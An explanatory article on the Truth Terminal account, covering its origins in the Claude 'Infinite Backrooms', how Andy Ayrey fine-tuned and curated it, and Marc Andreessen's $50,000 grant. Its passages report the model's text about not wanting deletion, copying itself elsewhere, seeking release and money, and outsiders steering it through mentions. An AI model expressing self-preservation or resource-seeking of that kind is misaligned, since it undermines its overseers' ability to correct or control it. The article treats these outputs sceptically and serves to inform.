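# Truth Terminal: the AI persona account, its $50,000 grant and its memecoin fortune

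## What was Truth Terminal, and where did it come from?

Truth Terminal is a large language model that has posted on X, formerly Twitter, since 17 June 2024. Andy Ayrey, a designer and researcher from New Zealand, built it and supervises the account. The posts mix crude jokes, musings about the model's own mind and the gospel of an invented religion. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person launched Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), a cryptocurrency token based on the religion. The account endorsed it, strangers sent tokens, and within about ten days the holdings in Truth Terminal's name were worth over a million dollars on paper. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), presents this as the story of a new kind of rich person, but points out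 that a human created the token and that the model could act only through Ayrey.

### Models, wallets and memecoins

A large language model is a program that continues text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) explains that the model takes a sequence of words and outputs the probability of every possible next word. Software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. After "Once upon a time", the word "there" is very likely, but if its probability were 0.9, one draw in ten would give a different word, and the rest of the story would follow from that word. The same model with the same input can therefore produce many different continuations, or branches.

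A chatbot uses the same machinery to continue a script. Each time the user writes, the software feeds the model the whole conversation so far, with the speakers labelled, and the model writes the chatbot's next line. The model does not run between turns. If it outputs "I often think about human history", Shanahan and Singler note, the sentence cannot refer to a process that goes on in the background, as it would for a person. The commercial chatbots of early 2024 also did not learn from a conversation while it was under way. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of the model as playing a character, which is a good way to approach Truth Terminal, whose posts are full of wishes, fears and plans.

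Two common ways to change the character are fine-tuning and prompting. Developers first train a network on a vast body of text. The result, a base model, continues any text it is given in the same voice. If someone asks it for help with homework, it may answer that it has to get its own done tonight, an example from Solana's *Slop World*, an issue of the newsletter Pirate Wires that Blake Dodge wrote after interviewing Ayrey. Companies then train the base model further until it reliably answers as a polite assistant. Further training of this sort, on a smaller and more selective body of text, is called fine-tuning, and it permanently changes the network's internal numbers, or weights. Prompting changes only the text that the model is continuing, not the weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. A prompt that gets a model past the limits of its assistant training is called a jailbreak.

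The money in the story is recorded on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. A wallet is an address plus a private key. Anyone can see the address and send coins to it, even without the owner's consent. The private key is a secret number that authorises transfers out, so whoever has it can move the funds, whatever name the public attaches to the wallet.

A memecoin is a cryptocurrency themed on an internet joke, with no earnings behind it. Shanahan and Singler describe its value as largely the product of hype among small investors, who trade on the lore around the joke as much as on anything else. Websites such as pump.fun let anonymous users create a coin and start trading it immediately, so the person who makes a coin doesn't need any connection to the person who made the joke. Lazar sees these coins as a way to put a price on "memetic fitness", an idea's capacity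 to spread.

Writers on AI safety had a reason to take notice when a language model appeared to be getting rich. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that capable systems would tend to gather resources even if nobody designed them to, using a seemingly harmless chess-playing robot as his example. Money, energy and computing power let a system take actions that it otherwise couldn't. For nearly any goal, then, some plan that starts by getting more of them will beat the plans that don't. A system that picks actions by their expected effect on its goal will pursue that plan unless the goal itself or the effort involved counts against it. Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes resource acquisition as one of several intermediate aims that agents with very different final goals would share.

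Money is the most general resource because it buys the others, including human labour, which matters a good deal to a system that can't do physical work itself. According to the argument, a system that seeks resources is dangerous because people need the same ones, and because a system that already has plenty is harder to stop. But the argument is about systems that plan, with a goal stable enough to plan for, some understanding of how money would serve that goal, and a means of spending it. A model can write "I need money" in character without any of these, much as it can write a pirate's demand for gold.

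### The Infinite Backrooms

Truth Terminal's character came out of conversations with a different model, Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in early March 2024. Ayrey, who ran a digital consultancy called Constellate, began spending his evenings talking to it through Anthropic's developer interface. He was looking for new ideas. He thought most of them were recombinations of old ones, and that a language model holds an enormous number of combinations nobody has tried, many of them hidden by its polite assistant persona. He would raise consciousness, sex or the dissolution of the self, then gently press for more, and the replies grew stranger.

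Ayrey then automated his own part by having two copies of Claude 3 Opus talk to each other. On 19 March he announced a website, later known as the Infinite Backrooms, that stored their conversations. One copy played a computer, using a prompt that Karan Malhotra of the AI group Nous Research had posted a few days earlier. The prompt casts the model as the command line of a fictional machine that can simulate worlds. Somebody types a command, and the model makes up what the machine would print. Ayrey added the second copy to type the commands. Each copy's output became the other's input, so an odd turn stayed in the text that both were continuing and made further odd turns more likely. No user was there to steer the conversation back to ordinary topics.

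The setting was far from neutral, though, as the opening message of one early conversation already set up a certain kind of story. The message, reproduced in Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*, invites Claude to explore "the boundaries of your cognition", promises that a human will guide the experiment step by step, and offers the keyboard command CTRL-C as a way to stop if things become too intense.

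By early April the site held more than 200 conversations. The total later reached about 9,000, and Ayrey told Solana's newsletter that roughly a third of them had drifted towards Hindu, Taoist or Buddhist ideas. Murray Shanahan got similar material that March from two long conversations with Claude 3 Opus, one of which used a prompt modelled on Malhotra's. He deliberately steered the conversations towards these subjects, and they produced a Buddha of the future, a cosmic destroyer and pages of mystical verse. Shanahan and Singler trace much of the imagery to scripture, science fiction and the writings of small online movements, and they find little reason to take the model's claims about its own consciousness at face value.

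In one Backrooms conversation, the two Claudes wrote a mock scripture about goatse, a shock photograph from the early web of a naked man stretching open his anus. The "Goatse Gospels" treated the image as a path to insight, on the principle that the profane and the sacred are the same. Ayrey thought the idea could spread as a meme, and he was struck that two programs had produced it by writing to each other.

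On 20 April 2024 he published a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se)*, with Claude as co-author. The paper is about religions that language models generate, which it calls "LLMtheisms", and uses the Goatse Gospel as its case study. According to Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, the affiliation on the paper was the Department of Divine Shitposting at the University of Unbridled Speculation. The paper is a joke in the form of a study, but it has a serious subject, which is what happens when models produce large numbers of ideas and some catch on with people.

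Ayrey's circle already had a theory about that, based on "hyperstition", a term for a fiction that helps to make itself true. The term comes from the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group around the philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land at Warwick University in the 1990s. Land thought markets especially prone to hyperstition, because confidence in a price can raise the price. Language models add a second loop, because stories about AI end up in training data, which supply the characters that later models play. Ayrey told the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, that the memes of today "become tomorrow's souls" (*Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*). He hoped to seed future training sets with trillions of words of hopeful writing. He had found by accident that this works very well on a single fine-tuned model, but nobody has shown that it would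 work on the scale he hoped for.

Ayrey prompted the two copies of Claude but did not fine-tune them. Some retellings say he first trained Claude on material from the darker parts of the internet, a mistake that has spread widely. He explained at the time, in a comment quoted by Know Your Meme, that he had told one Claude to pretend to be a command line and another to use it. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Claude 3 Opus, so he could not have retrained the model on his own. Loose wording may have added to the confusion, since the introduction to the CIP interview mentions a "modified version" of Claude and Lazar mentions a "liberated" one.

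### From conversations to a model

The model that Ayrey did fine-tune began as an attempt to copy himself. He wanted a program that would take his side of the conversation and talk to Claude indefinitely, and he planned to train it on his own chat logs. But he made an error in the code that, according to Solana's newsletter, filled most of the training data with moments when something he had written led Claude to refuse. The model ended up imitating Ayrey at his most provoking, in the voice of a teenager on an early-2000s internet forum, rather than the earnest and curious side he had hoped for. Some of the requests Claude had refused were for goatse memes, so the error probably also helped to fix the model on that subject.

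Other descriptions of the data emphasize different sources. Lazar agrees that it consisted of Ayrey's conversations with Claude, while Blockworks lists the Backrooms conversations, the April paper and unspecified material from obscure parts of the web. Ayrey told CIP that the dataset came to "maybe 500 megabytes", which is roughly 80 million words at about six bytes per English word. Claude 3 Opus had been out for little more than three months when Truth Terminal began to post, and no one could exchange that much text with a chatbot by hand in that time. Either the automated conversations supplied most of the text, or the faulty code repeated the same passages many times, or quite possibly both.

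The religion and the tone were both in the fine-tuning data because of things Ayrey had done, whether by choice or by mistake. He did not write the posts, and he says the result surprised him. Still, the fine-tuning data can explain the account's later talk of its purpose without assuming that the model arrived at its mission by reflection.

Truth Terminal was built on Llama, a model whose weights Meta releases, so anyone with enough computing power can retrain it. Lazar and CIP both report that Ayrey used the 70-billion-parameter version. Claude 3 wrote much of the training text, but Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) mistakenly describes it as the model the bot ran on.

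The version of Llama is less certain. The launch model cannot have been Llama 3.1, which several accounts name, because Meta released that on 23 July 2024, five weeks after the first post and two weeks after Andreessen's offer. Llama 3 is the most likely candidate, since Meta had released it in April with a 70-billion-parameter version, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta introduces Llama 3.1, its biggest and best open-source AI model* notes. But the older Llama 2 also came in that size, and neither Lazar nor CIP gives a version number. Ayrey may have moved the character to Llama 3.1 later, which would explain why accounts from that autumn name it.

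Ayrey told CIP that when he first ran the finished model, it produced text in his style, then text saying it did not want him to delete it. It also wrote about getting itself onto other computers. Such text is common in fiction about AI, and Ayrey had spent months drawing similar material out of Claude, so it is weak evidence of any wish to survive. Still, he has said that the model's humour and persistence persuaded him to do things on its behalf, including giving it a public account where it could make its case.

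Truth Terminal's first post is dated 17 June 2024, and Blockworks gives the same day for the account's launch. Solana's March 2025 newsletter dates both the idea for the model and the opening of the account to July 2024, which is too late. The first post read "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Four months later, when the account was famous and its tokens were in the news, the post had about 40 likes.

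## How were its posts made, and what did Andy Ayrey choose?

Truth Terminal posted by typing commands into an imaginary computer. The setup resembled the Infinite Backrooms, except that this computer had a command for posting to X. The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey controlled much of what it read beforehand and made the final decision on which posts stayed public.

### The posting loop

A log in the Infinite Backrooms archive records one pass through the loop. A help text for the terminal appears near the top, with an example of the posting command and an option for attaching a picture by its web address. A reminder follows, partly in capitals, that whoever is typing sometimes gets stuck on one thread of thought and must always return to Twitter, because "twitter post is your friend". The model had to continue this text with whatever a person at such a terminal would type next. It produced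 the command *twitter post*, followed by a post in quotation marks that began "I had a weird dream last night".

In the dream, the narrator was a machine learning model that kept repeating the same thoughts while trying to learn the board game Go. The narrator ends the post relieved to have woken up human. Nobody needed to script this, but the post probably got its subject from the reminder just above it, which was about getting stuck on one thread of thought. Whoever wrote the reminder, presumably Ayrey, seems to have meant it as a practical instruction rather than a topic.

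The model had no memory between sessions, so it could only "remember" what was in the text in front of it. Ayrey let it reread earlier conversations and posts, and it also read other people's posts on X. In October 2024 the account misspelled "groups", and traders who suspected a human typist sold their GOAT. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* quotes Ayrey's explanation that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter in a session, because it starts to imitate what it has seen. This is plausible, since a program that continues text will also continue the spelling. The typo was therefore poor evidence of a human author, though it didn't rule one out.

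The account's own posts about its sources are unreliable. On 5 July it posted that it was switching its main source of information from X to a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. Ayrey may have connected it to 4chan, but a model playing a character could also have made up the switch.

Because the model read X, strangers wrote part of its prompt. Anyone could mention the account, and a mention that reached the model became text for it to continue. Pirate Wires describes one post about a token that followed a threat to throw the AI into a bathtub with a microwave. People had a financial reason to send such messages. Squiffs reports in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin* that the account had floated a token which only people who engaged with it enough could buy, and that users promptly began "farming" interactions with it.

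Ayrey told CIP that he selects among the model's branches, finds "the salient parts", creates completions and works his way down into "branches of novelty". People who experiment with language models have software for this. *loom*, the guide to one such program, defines it as an interface for "writing branching texts". The user generates several continuations from one point, picks one and generates more from where it ends, and can return to an earlier fork if a path turns dull. Ayrey didn't tell CIP which program he used, but he described much the same procedure. A single post could therefore result from several human choices, some made well before the model wrote the posting command.

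The last step was posting to X. A line in the log beginning *twitter post* would look the same whether software detected the command and sent the post or Ayrey copied and pasted the text himself. In July 2024 he was apparently doing something close to copying and pasting. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* reports that he joked about doubts over the bot's independence but acknowledged that he was its curator, prompting the model and then posting its output. The post and people's replies could then go back into the text for the next round.

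### What Ayrey decided

By October, with GOAT in the news, Ayrey described a lighter role. According to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*, he confirmed that he controlled the account and said he watched its posts in case he had to "stop it from saying something racist". Marlon Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion...* adds that Ayrey had the log-ins but said he didn't use them to post. The table lists the choices for which some record exists.

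| Choice | What Ayrey did or said | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Said "there's no unsupervised posting yet" | July 2024 | Know Your Meme |
| Branches | Selected continuations and generated more text from them | Late 2024 | CIP |
| Mentions and replies | Said he would "need to rethink how mentions work" | October 2024 | Squiffs |
| Knowledge of its money | Planned to let the model see its wallet balance and act on it | October 2024 | Ettinger |
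| Deletions | Said he had deleted only two posts, both with the goatse photograph | By October 2024 | DL News, Ettinger |
| Filtering | Built a filter that reduced crypto interactions, and withheld some other material | By March 2025 | Pirate Wires |

Almost all of this comes from Ayrey himself. His admissions are easier to believe than his denials, because he had a financial interest in GOAT. By his own count, he held 1.25 million of the tokens that October. GOAT's appeal depended on the idea of an independent AI, so telling people that he supervised the posts did not help the price.

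There is less evidence about replies than about the rest. Ayrey could change how other people's posts reached the model, and so which ones it could answer. He may also have chosen individual mentions for it to reply to, but there's no evidence that he did.

It's hard to tell when, or whether, he stopped approving each post in advance. The word "yet" in his July remark suggests that he meant to. The two deletions don't establish that he had stopped, because neither report dates them and he could have approved a post and then changed his mind. He might even have approved one without seeing the picture, if he saw only a command with a web address in it. In the CIP interview, which took place after GOAT's rise, he still describes branch selection in the present tense. Perhaps he steered some sessions by hand and let others run while he watched.

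Ettinger also reports, from a question-and-answer session, that Ayrey was monitoring the account in real time "to reinforce its learning". This could mean retraining the model on posts he liked, or leaving them in the text that it would reread. Either way, a joke he let through would influence the model's later posts, while a rejected one would not.

The arrangement had changed by March 2025. Besides the crypto filter, Pirate Wires describes a forum run by Ayrey's research lab, Upward Spiral, where the model talked with people interested in AI consciousness, child development and dream analysis. The lab was also building what the article calls a bootcamp, meant to train models, including Truth Terminal, to have more "pro-social" values. Ayrey hoped to bring in a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet", so he was still withholding output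 nine months after the launch. He was also putting more effort into who the model talked with, which in October had largely been people on X with coins to sell.

### How he could choose and still not write

While traders were arguing about the typo, Ayrey said that Truth Terminal "writes all of its own tweets" and that he does "not inject messaging into its prompting". Both claims are consistent with everything in the table.

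The first half of the statement is about where the words come from. If Ayrey generates several posts, discards most of them and publishes one unedited, the model has written that post. His choice can still affect the account's slant, just as a newspaper editor affects the slant of a letters page by choosing which letters to print. A reader trying to explain that slant would also need to ask about the posts he discarded.

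The second half of Ayrey's claim takes more interpretation. The log proves that the prompt contained instructions, but "REMEMBER TO RETURN BACK TO TWITTER" is an instruction to post that leaves the content open. By "messaging", Ayrey most likely meant things he wanted the account to tell its followers, such as praise for a coin, and nothing in the log contradicts him on that reading. His claim is still narrower than it sounds. The dream post suggests that even a practical instruction can supply a topic. And when Ayrey addressed the account publicly, as he did in the exchange that led to the GOAT endorsement, his question became input like anyone else's. He could therefore ask a leading question on X without touching the prompt in the sense he seems to have meant.

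Neither sentence of the statement addresses how posts were selected, so someone could honestly say both after reading fifty candidate posts and publishing the one that suited him best. There is no evidence that Ayrey looked for posts that would make money, and he told CIP he was looking for novelty.

### What selection can do

Some arithmetic shows how much can depend on the choice of branches. Suppose that 5% of the branches from some point contain a particular message, say a recommendation of a certain coin. If software simply publishes the first branch it draws, the message appears one time in twenty. Now suppose an operator who wants that message reads 20 branches before choosing. Each branch has a 95% chance of lacking it, and the draws are independent, so the chance that all 20 lack it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore

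1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or about 64%.

The model writes every word, but if the operator reads 45 branches, the chance of finding a message that the model would rarely produce on a single try rises to 90%.

Choosing at several points along a path has a much larger effect. If a post needs three turns in a row, each present in 5% of the branches at its fork, the model unaided would take all three once in 8,000 attempts. An operator who reads 20 branches at each fork, 60 in total, would find all three about 26% of the time, and more often if he goes back and retries. These figures are only illustrative, because Ayrey didn't tell CIP how many branches he usually read, and the real shares would have varied with every change in the text.

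An operator who only picks from a menu contributes very little of the information in a post. Choosing one branch out of 20 supplies at most 4.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 20), where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. English text carries very roughly one bit per letter, so a post of 200 characters contains something like 200 bits. Nearly all of the jokes, imagery and voice must therefore come from the model and the text it was trained on. But whether to endorse a coin is a single yes-or-no question, which 4.3 bits are more than enough to settle, so the operator can decide the one thing in a post that traders care about even when the model wrote it.

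The calculation depends on the message being uncommon among the branches, but Ayrey has described a time when it was universal. Soon after traders discovered the account in October, he wrote, in a remark that Squiffs quotes, that "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling", meaning that every continuation he looked at promoted some coin. If so, his selection cannot have caused the promotion. He could choose among coins or among jokes about them, but to get a post about anything else, he would have had to go back to an earlier point or change what the model was reading. Otherwise, he could avoid promoting a coin only by publishing nothing.

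He probably didn't mean exactly 100%. If the true share had been 95%, a sample of 20 branches would have been all coin promotion 36% of the time, and someone who wanted a post on another subject would have had a 64% chance of finding one among the next 20. A patient operator might therefore still have had some choice, though he would have had to work hard to keep the account off the subject of the coin.

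The remark also suggests that the promotion came from the account's mentions, because Ayrey's proposed remedy was to rethink how mentions worked. Traders were filling them with talk of coins, and the model was continuing what it read. No individual trader controlled the account, and Ayrey, by his own account, was not steering it towards coins. However, he had built the system that let the traders' text in, and he could restrict what it let through, as he later did with the filter. The remark doesn't show how common such branches were in the quieter months before, or when the model endorsed GOAT. The endorsement would have been much more unusual if 5% of branches were like this than if 95% were, but the public post would look the same in either case.

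### What "semi-autonomous" meant

Descriptions of the account's independence vary widely. One of the strongest comes from Andreessen's own firm, a16z, whose podcast announcement, *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), describes "an autonomous chatbot" that generates its content "independently". Squiffs first says that artificial intelligence completely controls the account, but mentions its operators a few paragraphs later. CIP's introduction says the model has "limited autonomy" to post.

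An anonymous user of X's Community Notes, the system through which users attach corrections to posts, gave a more careful description. The note of 20 October, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), describes a "semi-autonomous bot" that writes its own content, which its human creator then curates and posts. That matches what Ayrey had said in July. It is weaker evidence about October, because two of the three articles it links to are about Andreessen's grant in July, and by October Ayrey was saying that he didn't post to the account.

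"Semi-autonomous" is a broad term. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five more specific levels, based on whether the user acts as an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the system's work, while an observer only watches it. Ayrey's role with Truth Terminal varied. When he navigated through branches, he was close to a collaborator, because he and the model were building the text together. When he checked finished posts before they went out, he was an approver. If some posts did go out unchecked in October while he watched for racism, he was nearly an observer for those, although he had the password and could delete them.

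The account was "semi-autonomous" in the sense that the model wrote the text without a script, but Ayrey could intervene at every other stage, from what the model read to whether a post stayed up on X. He had that power throughout, though how often he used it varied over time.

Ayrey was unsure that the word "agent" fitted, and his view was more modest than that of many of his admirers at the time. In the CIP interview, he himself asked where the agent was. He suggested first the model, which had talked him into doing things for it, and then the ideas, which had led other people to make coins. He then explained the bot's branch selection and concluded that the project didn't fit clearly into the usual discussion of agents.

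### What outsiders could check

Anyone could read the posts on X and see when they went up. Where Ayrey had published a log, a reader could match a command in it to a post on the account, which is good evidence that a model generated the words. Timing is weaker evidence. If Ayrey had to approve every post, the account should have gone quiet while he slept, unless he had queued posts in advance, whereas an unattended program could post at any hour. Long silences at night in New Zealand would have pointed to approval by hand, but posts at four in the morning would have proved little, because Ayrey used to spend his evenings talking to Claude and might still have been awake.

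Outsiders could not see the discarded branches. A log with a matching post looks the same whether Ayrey took the first continuation or the fiftieth. To tell the difference, an outsider would need the fine-tuned model and the exact text it was continuing, and could then generate a thousand branches and count how many endorsed a coin. Without that, the public record fits the 5% and the 95% in the examples above equally well. In October 2024 Ayrey promised a research paper, a roadmap and an artist's statement about the project. A paper that included complete prompts and rejected branches would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

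Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free*, by a group that included Karan Malhotra, whose prompt had started the Backrooms, uses Truth Terminal as its example of the "mechanical turk problem", named after the eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a man hidden inside. Even if an operator relays the model's words faithfully, he has the password, so he can write or delete posts himself and nobody else can tell. The group thought promises were the wrong way to address this problem. An operator also can't prove that he has forgotten a password.

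The group's alternative was a bot called TEE_HEE, which ran inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The program took over an email account and an X account, replaced both passwords with ones it generated, and removed phone numbers, connected apps and open sessions that a person could use to get back in. The processor then issued a signed certificate identifying the code that was running. Outsiders could compare the certificate with the published source code to check that no person was writing the posts. The bot posted every thirty minutes, and after seven days the program released the passwords to its makers in case something had gone wrong.

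Truth Terminal had no such certificate, so its followers had to take Ayrey's word. Even TEE_HEE required some trust, because its language model ran elsewhere, through a commercial service called OpenRouter, and its makers had to assume that the service returned the model's real output. A certificate could have ruled out a hidden typist or editor for Truth Terminal, but not influence through the training data or from people mentioning the account, because a sealed machine will still continue whatever text people put in front of it.

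## How did it come to receive $50,000 from Marc Andreessen?

Truth Terminal received the money after two days of public banter with Marc Andreessen on X. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular in the 1990s, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The Information reports that the account started with a few dozen followers. Andreessen came across it within weeks of its launch and began to joke with it and flatter it.

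The account appealed to Andreessen partly because it was rude. In an October 2024 episode of his podcast, which ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024) reproduces in edited form, he complained that the big companies' chatbots sound like a cross between the worst sort of schoolteacher and the worst sort of human-resources manager. He admired the hackers trying to make models funny.

### The exchange

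On 8 July 2024 Ayrey posted the model's plan for $5 million. Andreessen reposted this with the comment "FREE @truth_terminal". The account replied by going over the plan again, according to Know Your Meme. Blockworks quotes another line from the reply, "i'd also buy marc andreessen", which became a running joke.

Later that day the account announced that "marc and I are having a conversation about buying me and releasing me". Andreessen's comment had not mentioned a purchase, so the model may have come up with that idea itself. In the exchange that followed, as reported in International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the account turned down a sale and asked for a "mandate" that people respect its intentions to "make fart jokes, write poetry, and contemplate the goatse singularity". Andreessen answered, "I thought you wanted to buy me." The model replied that it had, but would now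 rather "set up a dynamic where you have an obligation to release me", or somebody equally good, as open source.

Andreessen couldn't have released the model, because the weights were Ayrey's to publish. He dropped the subject and suggested a "grant instead of an investment", meaning he would get nothing in return. Then he asked the model what it needed to fulfil its goals.

Andreessen later recalled that the model had already been posting about its need for funds, but in this conversation he was the one who proposed a grant and asked for a list.

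### The request

The model listed four things and gave prices for two of them. Squiffs quotes at length what the model wrote about those two, and DL News adds the request it made on Ayrey's behalf.

| Item | Amount | The model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "a CPU to call my own" | None reported | None reported |
| "ai tunings" | $10,000 to $15,000 | Would make it feel more "alive" and more capable of new kinds of art and thinking |
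| "financial security" | $20,000 to $30,000 | In case it got "locked up" or could no longer earn money |
| "token of appreciation" for "my creator" | None reported | None reported |

The two priced items total $30,000 to $45,000. Andreessen's $50,000 was enough for both even at the top of their ranges, which would leave $5,000 for the processor and for Ayrey.

Parts of the list make little practical sense as a budget. The sum for "ai tunings" is believable, since fine-tuning costs money, but one of the improvements it was meant to pay for was making the model more "gameObjectOriented", which runs two programming terms together and has no obvious meaning. The CPU is also an odd choice. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, and people normally run one that size on several graphics processors because an ordinary CPU would be very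 slow. Asking for a CPU seems to fit a story about a computer that wants its freedom better than a real plan for the model's independence.

The model also generated a pitch for the token sale that later led users to "farm" interactions with it. According to the pitch, selling only to people who engaged with the account would mean that only those with "a genuine interest in seeing me grow as a project" could sabotage it later. The worry behind the joke is sensible, because anyone who holds a lot of a small token can wreck its price by selling. But engagement with an account on X is a poor test of loyalty because it is very easy to fake.

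This pitch came before the payment, so a16z's podcast announcement has the order wrong when it says that the funding "sparked" the model's ambition to launch a token. At about the same time as the pitch for a token sale, the model's posts also included a demand for protection from "destruction / cancellation / tokenisation / commodification", which Know Your Meme quoted on 10 July.

Andreessen called the terms "acceptable" and asked for a bitcoin address. The account posted the address of a wallet Ayrey had created, and Andreessen sent the $50,000. Ayrey confirmed it had arrived. He also said he filtered the posts for "isms and infohazards", meaning bigotry and information that could do harm if it spread.

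Reports differ on the date. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* dates the transfer to 9 July, while International Business Times puts the whole conversation on Wednesday, 10 July. Time zones explain most of the difference. Each X post has an ID number that encodes when it was posted, and the ID of Andreessen's post offering the money gives 00:57 UTC on 10 July. That was 5:57 p.m. on the 9th in California and 12:57 p.m. on the 10th in New Zealand. Ayrey's post about the $5 million, dated the same way, went up less than 43 hours earlier.

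### How Andreessen described the payment

In October, as the price of GOAT climbed, a widely read post on X claimed that Andreessen had sent the bitcoin to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild". On 15 October he gave his own version, quoted by DL News. He said he had sent a "personal" sum that summer to the account "and its creator @AndyAyrey", as a "no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to support independent AI research. He said he otherwise had nothing to do with GOAT and did not own any.

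He had an obvious reason to say so, because buyers were treating his name as a recommendation. But he had already called the payment a grant in July, so the central point of his statement was not a later invention. There is less support for "research" in the July conversation, which was about fart jokes, a CPU and a token sale. Outsiders can't easily confirm his claim to own no GOAT, because blockchain addresses carry no names, but none of the reports contradicts him.

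Andreessen said more on the podcast, which a16z released on 22 October. ChainCatcher's English text was apparently translated into Chinese and back (it renders "goatse" as "gochi"), so it is more reliable for the substance of his remarks than for their wording. He recalled that he had considered sending the bot a term sheet, which sets out the proposed terms of an investment. He then decided that a random bot without a coherent business plan was not worth investing in, and gave it a grant instead. He added that this was effectively the same as sending the money to Ayrey, though he maintained that he had negotiated with the bot.

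Andreessen had also wondered whether the whole thing was a hoax and Ayrey was a comic genius writing the jokes himself. According to the podcast transcript, those doubts went away over a few months of private messages, in which Ayrey sent logs of the model's conversations. The transcript attributes the messages to Ben Horowitz, a16z's other founder and the podcast's co-host, but the speaker labels are probably wrong, because Andreessen's next lines are about the logs Ayrey had sent him. The account was three weeks old when Andreessen posted "FREE @truth_terminal", so if the messages began after he found it, most of them came after he had paid. He may have sent the $50,000 while still half suspecting that a person was writing the posts.

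Andreessen's firm, a16z, later funded Ayrey's work as well. On 26 June 2025, *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced the third batch of the firm's open-source AI grants, a programme it describes as "grant funding (not an investment)". The recipients included "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)", for work on AI autonomy and cultural influence through "semi-autonomous agents". The announcement does not give the amount. Andreessen had praised two other recipients, the pseudonymous researchers Janus and Pliny, alongside Ayrey on the podcast. The 2025 grant was separate from Andreessen's personal gift of 2024, but both supported an independent tinkerer whose experiments he enjoyed.

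### Did the model talk him into it?

Protos reports that Andreessen knew "of course" that he was giving the $50,000 to Ayrey, and that the two men played up the bot's independence for an audience. This differs from the most widely told version, in which a language model persuaded an investor to give it the money.

When Protos published this, it offered no direct evidence of what Andreessen had been thinking in July, but there is some in his own later statements. On 15 October he named Ayrey as a recipient, and a week later he said outright that paying the bot amounted to paying its creator. He made both remarks after the fact, when it suited him to sound like a sober patron of research. But a professional investor who asks a chatbot for its bitcoin address would probably assume that a human was behind the wallet, and Ayrey had been posting openly about the model from his own account.

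Protos calls the payment an investment, which goes a little too far because Andreessen got no stake in anything. There is also no sign that he and Ayrey planned the exchange. They didn't need to, because Andreessen could address the bot as if it were a start-up founder and Ayrey only had to let the replies through. Ayrey, who would receive the money, was still approving every post at that stage, including the request for a token of appreciation for the bot's creator.

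The case that the model persuaded Andreessen is weaker but has some merit. Its posts attracted him, by his account because he found them funny, and he had no other evident reason to notice a web designer in rural New Zealand. The figures in the request also fit the sum he sent closely enough that they may well have determined it. Ayrey might have got nothing if he had asked a16z under his own name for $50,000 for a foul-mouthed chatbot.

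But Andreessen does not seem to have been reluctant or misled, as someone talked out of money would be. He opened the conversation, proposed the grant, asked for the budget and accepted it without haggling. The sum was also small for him. Know Your Meme calls him a billionaire, and $50,000 out of $1 billion is the same proportion as $5 out of $100,000. The grant is therefore weak evidence that Truth Terminal was unusually persuasive.

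The reports also don't record Andreessen agreeing to the model's first requests, which were an obligation to release it as open source and a mandate to respect its intentions. The grant was unconditional, so Ayrey did not have to follow the budget or publish the weights. Protos is therefore closer to the truth about the transaction itself, in which an investor knowingly paid a person. The model contributed by entertaining Andreessen enough that he wanted to pay.

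### What happened to the bitcoin

The model described several plans for the money. On 10 July Know Your Meme reported that the model would pay for computing and upgrades, set up a server on the chat platform Discord and "pay some humans to help me out". Accounts that appeared to belong to real people soon replied asking for work. When Know Your Meme asked the model directly, it answered that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then run a campaign to elect him prime minister of New Zealand, which it gave a better than even chance of success. Andreessen remembered another plan, for a server farm in a lush forest beside a stream.

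These answers have little in common with one another or with the list it had given Andreessen, so they are a poor guide to how anyone would use the funds.

The only spending on record is a $1,000 payment that Andreessen described on his podcast. He said that soon after the grant, the model, frustrated that it couldn't make pictures, bargained with Ayrey and paid him to connect it to an image generator. Its posting command already let it attach a picture by web address, but it had no way to create new ones. Ayrey built the connection, and the account began to post visual memes as well as text. By Andreessen's count, $49,000 remained, and the model was still fantasising about how to use it.

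This is second-hand, and Andreessen may have been telling it for laughs. If it is accurate, the one known purchase was something the July request had not mentioned, and the payment went to Ayrey, who had created the wallet it came from. The $49,000 looks like the original $50,000 minus that payment rather than the wallet's actual balance, because the bitcoin's dollar value would have changed since July. Neither man appears to have published an account of what happened to the rest. The public ledger can show when coins left the wallet and where they went, but not what they were used to buy.

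## Who created the GOAT token, and why did its price rise?

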